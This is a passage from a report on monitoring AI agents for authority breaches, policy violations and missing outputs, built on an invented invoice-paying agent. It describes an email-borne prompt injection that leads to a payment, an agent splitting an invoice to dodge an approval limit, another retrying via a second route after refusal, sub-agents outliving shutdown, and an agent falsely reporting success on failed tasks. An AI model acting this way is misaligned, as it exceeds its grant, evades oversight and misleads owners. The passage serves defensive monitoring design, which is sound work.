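AI agents are especially prone to this confusion because they receive instructions and data as the same kind of text. Surapani and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One email contains an instruction to make a payment, and the agent passes it to a finance agent without mentioning that the user had asked only for a summary. The finance agent has valid credentials, so the bank makes the payment. In effect, the email's sender used the agent's authority over the company's money without having any of their own.

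Every credential in this example is genuine, so a monitor can detect the breach only by tracing the payment back to whoever asked for it. Surapani and colleagues recommend keeping a record of who passed authority to whom and another of where each piece of content came from. The first would show that the user granted only the power to read, and the second that the idea of paying came from an email.

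### What a grant should record

A monitor can check a grant of authority only if somebody has recorded it in enough detail. The table shows what the fictional company might record for its invoice agent.

| Entry | Invented grant | What a monitor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Who granted it | The finance manager, whom the board has empowered to delegate payments | Whether this person could give the power |
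| To which agent | The invoice agent, under its own account | Whether a different agent used the grant |
| Acts and purpose | Paying suppliers' invoices that match an order and a receipt | Whether each payment settled such an invoice |
| Limit | $10,000 per payment without further approval | The amount of each payment |
| Period | Until 31 December, or until the manager withdraws it | Whether the grant was in force at the time |
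| Passing it on | Sub-agents may read invoices but not pay them | Which agent sent each payment instruction |

South and colleagues propose putting much of this into a delegation token, a digital document that the user signs. It refers to two other tokens, one identifying the user and one identifying the agent. The delegation token can include the agent's goal and the limits on its work, and it should include an expiry time or a way for a service to check whether the user has revoked it. A bank or website that receives the token can verify who authorized the agent before letting it act. The design extends OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, which already let people give one online service limited access to their data on another.

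The purpose is the hardest entry to express in a form that software can enforce. South and colleagues distinguish limits on resources, such as the files an agent may open, from limits on tasks, such as "draft a financial report". Ordinary software can reliably enforce resource limits because files and databases can be listed. Task limits are harder to enforce because tasks are open-ended, and a description in plain English may mean different things in different contexts. They propose having a language model translate the user's English into exact rules about resources, which the user then reviews. The agent is still told its task, but the rules limit the damage if it misunderstands. An agent can still use permitted files for the wrong purpose, so a monitor needs to check for that.

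Surapani and colleagues, who cite South's group, emphasise that authority can become stale during a long job. An agent's token may still be valid after the agent has finished the task the token was meant for, and a call that was proper as the first step may no longer be proper as the fiftieth. Under a similar rule for people in the Restatement, actual authority ends when circumstances change so much that the agent should reasonably conclude that the principal would no longer consent. For example, if a supplier goes bankrupt, an earlier instruction to pay it a deposit may no longer be good, even though nobody has withdrawn it.

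*Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026) lists permitted counterparties, transaction types, and single and total spending limits among the contents of a grant. It separates the record of a grant from its current validity, which the system rechecks each time someone wants to rely on the grant. It also ties each human approval to one exact transaction. The system computes a digest, a short code derived from details such as the payee, account and amount, and any material change produces a different code. If the invented finance manager approves $14,000 for one bank account, nobody can use her approval to pay another. The paper is a useful checklist, but its authors are executives of ChainIT, whose product it describes, so it is not independent evidence that the product works.

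### Passing authority on

Agents often split a job among subagents, and authority can grow at each handover. The basic rule is that an agent can't pass on more authority than it has. The Restatement adds that an agent may appoint a subagent only if it has the authority to do so, so the grant needs an entry on delegation.

*DelegateGuard* (2026) turns the basic rule into conditions that a program can check. If G_p is the parent's grant and G_c the grant it wants to give a sub-agent, the system creates G_c only if

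- purpose(G_c) is the same as purpose(G_p) or a narrower part of it,
- labels(G_c) ⊆ labels(G_p), where labels are the classes of data the agent may use,
- operations(G_c) ⊆ operations(G_p),
- sinks(G_c) ⊆ sinks(G_p), where sinks are the places it may send data, and
- depth(G_c) < depth(G_p), where depth limits how many more times the authority can be handed on.

For example, an agent that is allowed to summarise confidential contracts and show the result to the user can create a sub-agent to format the summary. It can't authorise the sub-agent to send the summary to an outside website, because the agent's own grant doesn't include that destination. The remaining delegation depth falls at every handover, so the chain of sub-agents must eventually end.

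These conditions compare one parent with one sub-agent, so they don't limit what several sub-agents can spend together. Suppose the invented agent has $30,000 left in its daily budget and creates four sub-agents that may each spend $10,000. No sub-agent has a larger budget than its parent, but together they could spend $40,000. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) therefore requires that the budgets of all sub-agents working at the same time total no more than the parent has left. It also requires that no sub-agent's grant outlast its parent's.

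*Bounded Agents* (2026) has the surrounding software calculate each agent's scope as

S(p_i) = S(p_{i−1}) ⊓ S_role(p_i)

An agent can do only what both its predecessor's scope and its own role allow. In the invoice example of Surapani and colleagues, the first agent's scope was limited to reading invoices, so the finance agent could not have paid anything on that request, even though its role includes paying invoices. The agents cannot influence how their scopes are calculated.

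Delegated authority can also remain in use after the agent that delegated it is gone. Reid and colleagues describe sub-agents that continue to run unseen after somebody shuts down their supervising agent. They recommend passing the shutdown on to the sub-agents and checking every privileged action against current authority, especially after a handover or a delay. A request from another agent should not count as proof of authorisation.

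### Signals of a breach

When the grant of authority is exact and the trace of the AI's actions is complete, a monitor can detect breaches by comparing them. Often the grant is inexact or the trace is incomplete, so the monitor has to rely on indirect signals, each of which can have an innocent explanation.

In the PocketOS case, the signal was the use of credentials issued for something else. If the hypothetical invoice agent makes a payment with the payroll system's login, something is probably wrong. But a colleague may have told it to use that login because its own had expired, or several programs may share one login. A list of who may use each credential, and for what, would settle the first case unless the colleague had no authority to lend the login. Shared logins give the monitor little evidence because they don't show which program acted. In ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises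 need to gain control of their own AI*, Paul Cragg of the security firm NormCyber recommends giving each agent its own account, with the minimum access it needs and permissions that last only for the task.

The signal in the Medicare case was a second route tried after a refusal. Chetan Arora of Monash University told The Indian Express that the system should have treated this sequence as a red flag instead of background noise. But agents run into errors all the time, and their owners usually want them to try again. If the invented bank's main connection is down, the agent may be supposed to use the backup. The reason for the refusal is the best guide to whether a second attempt is suspicious. Trying again is reasonable after "service unavailable", but "access denied" is a decision by whoever controls the resource, so another route to it needs an explanation. The explanation may be innocent,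 for example if the agent asked the owner and was given proper access.

Acts just under a limit may mean that an agent is avoiding approval. Suppose about 10 of the invented agent's 480 payments on a normal day are between $9,000 and $10,000, and one day there are 22. Under the same assumptions as for the hourly count of payments, 22 is nearly four standard deviations above the mean and unlikely to be chance. But suppliers might have caused the increase, since they have a reason to charge $9,900 if they know that invoices under $10,000 get paid faster. The monitor should compare the payments with the invoices as they arrived, because an amount the supplier chose isn't evidence against the agent.

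Slow growth in the tools used is harder to notice. Arora warns that an agent may gradually end up doing far more than anyone approved without any single dramatic step. A monitor that compares each month only with the month before will miss this. Suppose it raises an alarm when the number of tools an agent uses rises by more than 20% in a month, and the agent starts with 5 tools and adds one a month. The first increase is exactly 20% and later ones are smaller, so the monitor never raises an alarm, even though the agent is using 11 tools after six months. The monitor should instead compare the current list of tools with the original grant. The growth may be legitimate if the agent's job has grown too, but then somebody should have approved a new grant. A software update can also rename a tool or split it in two, which looks like growth but doesn't change what the agent can do.

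Finally, a sub-agent may have wider powers than its parent. This breaks the delegation rules if the parent granted those powers, but they may have come from elsewhere. For example, a finance manager may give a company's payment agent a separate grant to make payments for several other agents, none of which can pay anyone themselves. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* allows for this by requiring a new grant from an independent authority whenever a sub-agent needs more power than its parent has. The monitor should look for that grant and check that the request came from someone entitled to make it. Without the second check, a legitimate payment agent can become a confused deputy, using its authority on behalf of someone who has no right to it.

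All five signals work only if someone has decided what the agent may do. In Arora's words, "A monitoring system can only be as good as the boundary it checks against." Many companies have only an unwritten sense of good behaviour, and if an alarm is based on that, people will argue about what the agent was supposed to do.

### One invoice, three payments

Suppose the invented agent receives an invoice for $24,000, which needs the finance manager's approval. The agent enters it in the accounting system as three part-invoices of $8,000 each and pays them on a Monday, the following Thursday and the Tuesday after that. Each payment is below the $10,000 limit, but not close enough to it to stand out. Each also matches an entry in the system, so reconciling payments with invoices would show nothing missing.

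| Check | What it finds | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|
| Each payment against the $10,000 limit | $8,000, three times | No |
| Payments between $9,000 and $10,000 | None of the three | No |
| Total per supplier per day | $8,000 on each of three days | No |
| Total per supplier over 30 days | $24,000 | Yes, above $10,000 |

Of these checks, only the sum by supplier over time reveals the pattern, but it proves little by itself. A supplier that sends a genuine invoice for $3,000 every week also passes $10,000 within the month, so the alarm should lead to a second check of the original invoices and orders. The agent split the invoice if the supplier sent only one for a single delivery, but not if the contract provided for three deliveries and three instalments.

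Splitting the invoice was a breach if the limit is read in light of its purpose, which is obviously to let the manager decide on large expenses. Read literally, the grant in the table above allowed the payments, since none exceeded "$10,000 per payment". But a human clerk could not reasonably believe that the manager would be happy to have a $24,000 invoice cut into thirds to avoid asking her, so the clerk would have no actual authority under the Restatement's test. The agent's limit should be read the same way, so the payments were a breach whether the agent meant to avoid the limit or had merely found that smaller payments went through.

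The company would do better not to depend on that argument. It could apply the limit to each invoice as the supplier sent it, and add a monthly total for each supplier above which the agent must ask. Blackburn and colleagues include total limits in their grants and have the system reserve part of the total before each payment, so that two simultaneous payments can't both use the same remaining amount. Information is harder to add up than money. Surapani and colleagues regard limits on what an agent may piece together from many permitted sources as one of the main unsolved problems in the field.

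### How common breaches are

There is no reliable estimate of how often agents exceed their authority. IT Brew's *Most organizations have agents acting outside of intended scope* describes a survey of 202 IT and security leaders, 65% of whom reported that an AI agent had acted outside its intended scope at their organisation. Of those, 29.2%, or about 19% of the whole sample, reported a measurable effect on the business, such as exposed data or lost money.

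Only 34.2% checked an agent's authorisation at the moment it tried to act. Another 37.6% relied on periodic policy reviews, and 21.3% on the standing permissions they had assigned. Although 48.5% felt very confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, only 32.7% gave agents the minimum access to begin with.

Enterprise Management Associates ran the survey for Cequence Security, a vendor that paid for it and benefits when companies worry about their agents. "Outside its intended scope" is also broader than an authority breach. An agent that answered a question on the wrong subject might count, and one occurrence was enough. However, an organisation that reviews permissions once a quarter may not know about every breach. The 65% figure shows that many security leaders recognise the problem, but it does not measure the share of agents or actions involved.

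Tests can count unsanctioned actions directly, but only under artificial conditions. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 runs, all of them in 10 runs (about 8%). Because the conditions were unlike ordinary use, this rate is not a reliable estimate for a company's own invoice processing. Reports of real incidents do not give a rate on their own, because nobody knows how many runs passed without incident. For example, Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations of security incidents involving its agents.

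### When the owner chose "Always allow"

Few people would claim that the agents in the Medicare and PocketOS cases had the authority to do what they did. A smaller incident in September 2026 is harder to judge. The technology reviewer Matt Robb was using Meta's agent, Muse, to sell a keyboard. Mint reports that Muse accepted an offer of $600 and gave the buyer Robb's address for the pickup. Robb had expected it to ask him before accepting an offer, but later realised that he had chosen "Always" when Muse asked for permission. Meta said that Muse had not breached any privacy controls, but promised to make the permission prompt clearer. The price was also displayed incorrectly.

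Muse clearly acted within its permissions, so the dispute is about authority. One view is that there was no breach, because authority depends on what the principal communicates, as the agent would reasonably understand it, and not on what he privately expects. By choosing "Always", Robb told Muse that it did not need to ask again. If an unspoken expectation could override a recorded choice, no record of a grant would settle a dispute, and people could disown any bargain they came to regret. On this view, sharing the address adds little to the complaint. A buyer has to know where to collect the keyboard, so authority to sell it implies authority to give the address, much as a request to fix the brakes may imply authority to order the parts.

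The other answer is that "Always" settles how often Muse has to ask, but not which acts the permission covers. Someone who lets an assistant reply to buyers without checking every message has not necessarily authorised it to agree a price, since accepting an offer may commit the seller in a way that a correctable reply does not. Meta wrote the prompt, and its promise to make it clearer suggests that users other than Robb could have misunderstood it too. People also choose "Always" for reasons that have little to do with trust. South and colleagues warn that frequent requests lead users to approve them without proper review, and Surapani and colleagues say the same fatigue leads users to grant broad "remember my approval" permissions. A click made to stop the requests is weak evidence that the owner wanted the agent to conclude a sale.

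The answer should depend on the wording of the prompt. If it mentioned accepting offers, Robb granted that authority, even if he read the prompt carelessly. If it mentioned only messages or access to his account, a reasonable user would still have expected Muse to ask before the sale, so Muse exceeded its authority while staying within its permissions. Mint does not quote the prompt. On the facts it reports, the case that Robb granted the authority looks somewhat stronger, because he himself traced the sale to the setting he had chosen, but there is still a credible case for a breach.

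A monitor that compared the sale with the recorded setting would have raised no alarm under either answer, because the setting was the only record of what Robb wanted. A better prompt would include a separate question about acts that commit the owner, and a request for a limit. If Robb had recorded that Muse could accept any offer of at least $650, the $600 sale would have been a breach that software could have detected or blocked.

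## Telling the three failures apart

The same alarm can have different causes. If one of the invented company's suppliers is still unpaid on Friday evening, the agent may have crashed, a control may have blocked a payment that broke policy, or the agent may be waiting for the finance manager. Whoever receives the alarm has to work out which, because restarting the agent would help only if it had crashed.

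### Four questions

A person investigating an alarm can ask these questions in order:

1. Is the monitor's record complete?
2. Is every output that was due in the system of record?
3. Did any act or omission break a rule that binds everyone who does this work?
4. Was this agent empowered to do what it did?

Checking that the record is complete comes first, because a gap in it can look like any of the three failures. A lost connection to the ledger looks like missing payments, and an unlogged telephone call looks like a policy violation. An action that the manager approved by email looks like an authority breach if the monitor reads only the approvals database. A record can also be complete enough to answer one question but not another. If the ledger is sound but nobody logs calls, the company can still find unpaid invoices, but it has to answer "unknown" when asked whether the telephone rule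 was followed.

The check for due outputs is next because it needs only two lists and a clock, and because more invoices fall due while people investigate. Even if every output is in place, the function may still be failing. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) gives the example of a lender's credit model. As the lender moves into a new group of customers, the model still scores every application on time, but its decisions get steadily worse.

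The question about rules comes before the one about authority because an approval can't excuse a breach of a rule that also binds the person who approved. An investigator who started with authority might find the manager's signature on a payment and close the case, even though the payment had no delivery receipt. Software makes this mistake more likely because, according to *Allowed, or enabled, that is the question*, computer systems generally treat permission to do something as the same as the power to do it. But a finance manager may well have the power to send a payment that the company's rules forbid.

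*CAGE-1* (Sure, 2026), a scheme for evaluating companies' agents, separates policy violations from authority breaches. In one of its invented cases, a finance agent receives a request to pay a vendor $75,000, and policy requires further approval for payments above $50,000. The system records the requester's authority (she could create payments but not approve one this large) separately from the unmet policy condition. It then holds the payment and refers it to someone who can approve it.

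The investigator should ask all four questions even after finding one failure, since a single act can involve several. The order of the questions applies only to diagnosis. If money is going to an unknown account, the company should block payments before diagnosing the failure.

### The substitution test

Policy violations and authority breaches are the hardest to tell apart. This report proposes its own test, which nobody has tried in practice. The test is whether the same action would have been acceptable if a properly empowered person had taken it. If so, the failure is an authority breach. If not, it is a policy violation.

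The imagined person must have the power to perform that kind of act, but not to change the rules. A board of directors could abolish the rule about delivery receipts, so if directors could stand in for the agent, every breach of the company's own rules would count as an authority breach.

The agent paid the $24,000 invoice in three parts of $8,000. These payments were an authority breach, because the finance manager may approve that sum and could have paid it in instalments without objection. But the agent also entered three part-invoices that the supplier had never sent. If the company requires its entries to match suppliers' documents, those entries are a policy violation, because the manager couldn't properly have made them either. The investigator therefore has to test each fault separately.

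A payment without a delivery receipt is a policy violation because the rule forbids even the manager from making it. If the payment was also for $14,000 and lacked approval, that is a second fault. The investigator tests for this second fault by assuming the receipt existed and considering only the amount.

The law of ratification, which lets a principal adopt an act after the event, draws a similar line. Chest of Books' *Authorization By Ratification*, a chapter from an old legal textbook, explains that nobody can ratify an act they could not have authorised, such as an illegal one. *Legal Power* makes the underlying point that "no person has the legal power to steal". The parallel is weaker for a company's internal rules. The company may ratify a payment that broke its handbook, but this doesn't undo the agent's violation.

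Software could run part of the test. The policy function of Kaptein and colleagues takes the agent's identity as an input, so a monitor could rescore a flagged action with the manager's identity in place of the agent's. If the score fell from 1 to 0 and nothing else had changed, the problem was who acted. Sure's scheme includes a similar step called replay, which reruns the held $75,000 payment after approval and confirms that it now goes through.

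### An objection from separation of duties

Many organisations split sensitive work between people so that no one can complete it alone. *L3M* (2026) describes software for running agents, with some of these splits built in. For example, an agent can grant powers to the sub-agents it creates but never to itself.

Suppose the invented company adopts a rule that whoever enters an invoice above $10,000 may not approve it. The finance manager goes on leave and properly authorises the agent to approve invoices of up to $20,000. The agent enters an invoice for $14,000 and then approves it. This is a policy violation, because the agent had the authority to enter and approve the invoice but broke a rule that binds everyone, including the manager. The substitution test wrongly classifies it as an authority breach, because the approval would have been acceptable if the manager's deputy had given it.

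Replacing the agent at every step, instead of only the last, fixes the test. If the manager had both entered and approved the invoice, she would have broken the rule too, so the test now correctly identifies a policy violation.

But it may be unclear who counts as one actor. If the agent enters an invoice and creates a sub-agent to approve it, separate accounts have done the two steps, as the rule requires. However, nobody has checked the invoice independently, because the sub-agent took its instructions from the agent whose work it was approving. The company can settle this by adding that an approver may not take instructions from whoever entered the invoice.

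If no person with authority could properly have done the same thing, the agent violated policy. If somebody else could have, the agent probably breached its authority, but the investigator still has to read the agent's grant of authority and look for rules that depend on who did the other steps. For a simple spending limit, this check takes a minute or two.

### Mixed cases

**A control blocks a payment and the invoices pile up.** Suppose software that checks payments before they reach the bank refuses a $6,000 payment to an unconfirmed account. The agent keeps resubmitting it, and 40 other invoices wait behind it. The refused payment isn't a policy violation because it never went out, although the attempt is worth recording. Each of the other 40 becomes a missing output when its deadline passes. The agent should set the refused invoice aside for a person and carry on with the rest, and the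 control should stay in place.

Automatic responses can cause the same trouble. *AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) describes a system that checks for incidents after each step of an agent's work. One check detects whether the agent has copied a sensitive file into an unprotected directory. If it has, the agent deletes the copy, ends its original task and writes a new rule to prevent a repetition. On three types of agent, the system detected incidents, repaired them and prevented their recurrence more than 90% of the time. Those rates measure incident handling, and a task that ends early may still leave somebody without the result they needed. The new rule can also be too broad. In the paper's example, it blocks any plan to copy files from system directories into users' folders, even if the files aren't sensitive.

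**An agent waiting for approval can appear to have failed.** At 10:40, the hypothetical agent asks the manager to approve a $14,000 payment. It handles one invoice at a time, so it does nothing more until she replies. Ten minutes later, the watchdog raises an alarm. An engineer who restarts the agent may lose the request. A list of invoices on hold, showing when each hold began and who has to act, would prevent this mistake. The monitor should also confirm that the request reached the manager, because the agent's report that it is waiting doesn't prove that she received it. If she hasn't answered by the due date, the payment is a missing output even though the agent did everything right, and the alarm should go to her deputy.

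**An agent keeps every rule but uses powers that nobody gave it.** The invoice agent finds an employee's $300 travel claim that the payroll clerk has overlooked. The claim has receipts and the manager's approval, and the agent pays it to the right account through its own bank login. The payment breaks no payment rule, but the agent's grant covers only suppliers' invoices. This is an authority breach because the payment would have been proper if the clerk had made it. Nobody has a reason to complain, so probably only a comparison with the grant will reveal the breach.

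One kind of failure may also lead to another. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) discusses agents that keep failing at a task while using more resources or reaching beyond their scope. Its sample rule tracks how much reasoning an agent has used and how often it has tried to probe outside its scope, and can require approval for any further action. Repeated failures alone might only mean that the task is hard, but together with the probing they suggest that the agent is looking for a way around a limit, as in the Medicare case.

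**A single payment can involve all three failures.** A supplier's invoice for $14,000 is due on Friday, with a matching order and receipt. A fraudster emails new bank details in the supplier's name. On Friday afternoon, the agent pays the full amount to the new account without telephoning the supplier or asking the manager. This violates policy, because it breaks the telephone rule, and it exceeds the agent's authority. Both failures are certain as soon as the money leaves. By that evening the output is also missing, because the real supplier has received nothing. Reconciliation will reveal this only if it also compares account numbers.

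### The three failures compared

Nobody has counted how often alarms have innocent explanations, so the innocent explanations in the table are judgements based on the cases in this reference.

| | Missing output | Policy violation | Authority breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | A result due by a stated time | A rule that binds everyone who does the work | The agent's own grant of authority |
| Data needed | An independent list of what was due, the system of record and a clock | The acts in order, with their details, and the version of the rule then in force | The grant, any approvals, the identity of the agent and the source of the request |
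| Most telling signal | A due item with no matching entry after the deadline | An act without the step that had to come before it | Use of a power or credential issued for something else |
| Commonest innocent explanation | The item was properly on hold | The step took place but nobody recorded it | Someone entitled to approve the act did so outside the system |
| First response | Restore the service by another route | Stop that kind of act and repair the affected cases | Withdraw the agent's credentials and establish whether the organisation is bound |

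### Tying signals to responses

An organisation should decide in advance how it will respond to failures. *Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving every signal a preset action and a named person to whom it escalates. When a measurement crosses a hard limit, the system narrows what the agent may do. If breaches persist, it switches to a more conservative mode, and if the risk stays high, a person must authorise each commitment. The system logs every escalation with its reason. The paper is conceptual and reports no trial of the scheme.

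This ladder suits policy violations and authority breaches, where the agent is doing too much, but it could make a missing output worse. If the invented agent has stopped paying suppliers because its login expired, narrowing its powers won't get them paid. The response has to depend on the kind of failure as well as its severity.

*Risk Architecture for AI-Native Engineering Teams* (Iyer, 2026) covers more of the response by giving each area of risk an owner, a detection trigger and someone with the authority to contain the damage. For an agent's chain of actions, the trigger is an effect outside the declared scope, and the owner can stop the run. Iyer's list of failures includes an alarm that goes off when nobody has the authority to reverse what happened.

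Iyer scored how well a typical team that runs agents would detect, contain and escalate 15 kinds of failure, and rated five as poorly covered. Naming owners for three neglected areas moved all five out of the lowest band. These scores come from a model, not from observing teams, and Iyer acknowledges that they depend on the assumption that those areas currently have no owners. Three engineering managers who reviewed the list recognised nearly all of the failures, which supports the list more than the scores.

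### Restoring the service

When outputs are missing, the company needs another way to produce them, and people usually assume that staff can take over. Shelby argues that a documented fallback is a control only if the organisation has enough staff for it, they still know how to do the job without the AI, and they practise often enough to keep that ability. Shelby supports this with argument rather than measurement, but simple arithmetic backs the point about staffing.

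If an invoice takes a clerk three minutes, the invented company's 480 daily invoices need three full-time clerks. If it has kept only one, she can pay 160 a day, so a three-day outage leaves a backlog of 960. When the agent returns, its normal working day is already full, and clearing the backlog at one invoice a minute takes another 16 hours. Shelby warns that a bank using an AI assistant for customers' questions may also be tempted to cut staff. The bank has a workable fallback while its contact centre can handle the full volume of calls, but if it cuts the centre's staff too far, it loses that fallback without any visible failure.

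The company should therefore practise working without the agent, for example by switching it off one morning a quarter and timing the clerks. It should also decide beforehand how long suppliers can wait. UK financial regulators require firms to set such a limit, called an impact tolerance, for each important service. The clerks also need their own bank logins and approval limits so that they don't have to borrow the agent's login during an outage.

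### Repairing the affected cases

Stopping further violations is quicker than repairing past ones. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) separates three outcomes: blocking a harmful event, repairing what it changed, and repairing whatever was later built on that change. A high blocking rate is not evidence that the damage has been repaired. If the invented agent has been paying invoices without delivery receipts, the company can block such payments within minutes. It must then find the earlier payments, check whether the goods arrived, and correct any stock records or budgets that relied on them.

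Some repairs may be needed outside the company. Iyer describes teams that restore their own system after an error when others have already acted on the system's output. If the company recovers a mistaken payment, the supplier's books may still show the invoice as settled, so somebody has to tell the supplier.

### Establishing whether the organisation is bound

After an authority breach, the company should withdraw the agent's credentials before investigating, because the agent could otherwise repeat the breach. This also stops the agent's legitimate work, so the company needs its fallback here too.

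The company then has to find out whether it must honour what the agent did. Under the usual rule, stated in Trans-Lex's *Agent acting without or outside his authority*, that depends on apparent authority. Somebody should therefore collect whatever the company told the other side about the agent, such as the letter to suppliers.

If the company likes the result, it may prefer to ratify the act. Ratification gives an earlier act the same effect as if the agent had had actual authority, according to the Restatement definition quoted in the American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third Agency*. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *4.7 Ratification* requires a conscious decision to approve, made with full knowledge of the relevant events. The finance manager should therefore wait until she knows the facts before telling a supplier that the agent's promise stands.

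It is unclear whether a company can ratify a program's act. In the case that the American Law Institute reports, the court held that companies could not ratify a text message sent by a firm that was neither their agent nor claiming to be. The same reasoning could rule out ratifying a program's act, since Kleinberger doesn't count a program as a legal agent. The manager can avoid the problem by making a new agreement with the supplier in her own name. Whatever she decides, the monitor's log should record a breach, because the program acted before anyone had authorized it to.

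## False alarms, missed failures and where to set the threshold

Every alarm takes somebody's time, and when failures are rare, most alarms are false even if the monitor is accurate. Suppose one in every 1,000 payments by the fictional agent violates policy, and the company's monitor has a recall of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 2%. At 480 payments a day, the company can expect 0.48 violations a day, or about one every two days. The table shows how many alarms to expect at this false-alarm rate and at 0.1%.

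| Expected per day | False-alarm rate of 2% | False-alarm rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Violations flagged (95% of 0.48) | 0.456 | 0.456 |
| Sound payments flagged (out of 479.52) | 9.59 | 0.48 |
| All alarms | 10.05 | 0.94 |
| Precision | 4.5% | 49% |

At the 2% false-alarm rate, the monitor raises about ten alarms a day, and only one in 22 is real. Better recall would hardly help, since a monitor that caught every violation would still have a precision of only 4.8%. Sound payments outnumber violations by 999 to 1, so flagging even a small share of them produces far more false alarms than real ones.

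If b is the share of cases that fail (the base rate), r the recall and f the false-alarm rate, then

precision = br / (br + (1 − b)f)

When failures are rare, most alarms are real only if the false-alarm rate (f) is lower than about the failure rate (b) times the share of failures the monitor catches (r). For most of its alarms to be real, a monitor for one-in-a-thousand failures therefore needs a false-alarm rate below about one in a thousand.

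People tend to overlook the base rate, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) illustrates it with a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

Axelsson then considers an imaginary computer network that produces 1,000,000 log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records. Even a detector that flags all 20 records needs a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. If its recall drops to 70% at the same false-alarm rate, precision falls only to 58%. The figures are assumptions, but false alarms are the limiting factor whenever failures are this rare.

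Axelsson also feared that a security officer would learn to ignore the alarms, even if there were few enough to investigate. Nobody had tested this in computer security at the time, but studies of power stations and factories suggested that operators stop trusting a device well before half of its alarms are false. At ten alarms a day, all 50 of the invented company's alarms would be false in about one working week in ten. After a week like that, a clerk may not look closely at the next alarm.

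*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that acting on every alarm is expensive and ignoring them all makes the detector useless, and it studies waiting-time policies as a middle course. Another option is a second check on flagged cases. If the invented company ran a second monitor with the same error rates and reviewed only the payments that both flagged, precision would rise from 4.5% to 69%, while recall would fall only to 90%. These figures assume that the monitors' errors are independent, but two language-model judges that both take confident wording as evidence of success would often be wrong about the same cases.

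### When a case is worth reviewing

A monitor with low precision can still pay for itself. Let p be the probability that a particular case is a failure, F the cost of a needless review and M the cost of a missed failure. If the company reviews the case, it wastes F only if the case is sound, so the expected cost is (1 − p)F. If it doesn't review the case, it loses M only if the case is a failure, so the expected cost is pM. Reviewing is cheaper when pM is greater than (1 − p)F, which rearranges to

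p > F / (F + M)

Suppose a needless review costs the invented company $20 and a missed violation costs $2,000. A payment is then worth reviewing if its chance of being a violation is above a threshold of 20/2,020, or about 1%, so an alarm with a 4.5% chance of being real is worth reviewing. Each day, reviewing the ten alarms costs about $192 in needless reviews and prevents an expected loss of $912. Reviewing all 480 payments would cost about $9,590 in needless reviews and prevent an expected loss of $960. Lowering the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would cut the cost of needless reviews to about $10 a day.

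The formula's most demanding assumption is that p is a real probability, so that about one in 100 cases given a 1% risk are failures. Many monitors produce scores that only rank cases. To check whether a 1% score means a 1% risk, the company would need about 1,000 cases with that score to see even ten failures.

The formula also assumes that a review always finds the failure and prevents the whole loss. If reviews succeed only half the time, the company should replace M with M/2, which raises the threshold to about 2%. Another assumption is that staff have time to review every case above the threshold. If the clerk can review only five cases a day, she should choose the five with the largest expected saving.

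Finally, the formula assumes that one review doesn't affect the next. If Axelsson is right that false alarms make people careless, a needless review wastes the clerk's time and also makes later reviews less careful, so the company should set F higher.

### Adding up evidence during a run

An agent can get into trouble gradually, without any single step being bad enough to justify an alarm. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, is a method from the 1950s for detecting this kind of slow change. After each step, the monitor gives the step a risk score S and updates a running total W:

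W becomes max(0, W + S − k)

The monitor raises an alarm when W reaches a set threshold. At every step, it subtracts a small allowance, k, so that ordinary fluctuations don't add up to an alarm. In this invented run, k is 0.5 and the threshold is 3.

| Step | Score S | W + S − k | New W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | −0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
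| 5 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 6 | 1.9 | 3.2 | 3.2 (alarm) |

No single score exceeds 2, but together they trigger an alarm at step 6. A threshold of 1.5 would have triggered the alarm at step 3, but it would also have caused more false alarms on sound runs.

The total can't fall below zero, so an agent's earlier good behaviour can't offset later bad behaviour. Suppose the agent had first completed 20 quiet steps, each scoring −0.2. Without the floor, W would have dropped to −14, and the six steps in the table would have raised it only to about −11.

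### The CURA alarm

Kumar and colleagues built an alarm of this kind, CURA, for the desktop agent that claimed success in 64 of its 71 failed tasks. At each step, it combines six signals:

- how often the agent's written reasoning over the last ten steps included phrases such as "not working" or "going in circles"
- how unusual the step was for its type of action, judged by its duration, the change on the screen and the amount of text the model wrote
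- how far the next screen differed from a prediction
- how many tokens (fragments of words) the model produced
- how the agent's visits were spread over the screens it had seen
- how new the current screen was, with familiar screens counting as riskier

CURA puts the signals on a common scale and adds them up to get S. It doesn't need access to the model's internals or any further calls to a language model.

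Kumar and colleagues used only successful runs to set the threshold. They used some of these runs to show the software what normal steps look like and the rest to calibrate the threshold. They started with a high threshold and lowered it in stages, using a statistical test at each stage to check whether the false-alarm rate was below a chosen limit, such as 10%. They kept the last threshold that passed, which gives at least 95% confidence that the true false-alarm rate is within the limit. The method doesn't require examples of failures, so it suits a company whose agent rarely fails, but somebody still has to establish which runs succeeded.

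| Limit on the false-alarm rate | Threshold for W | False-alarm rate observed | Recall | Median warning before the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 42.70 | 2.4% | 28.2% | 42 steps |
| 10% | 16.97 | 6.6% | 42.3% | 31 steps |
| 20% | 5.47 | 15.9% | 60.6% | 19 steps |

With the 10% limit, CURA caught 42.3% of the failures, a median of 31 steps before the end of the run. The stricter settings have longer warning times, probably because only long runs reach such high totals.

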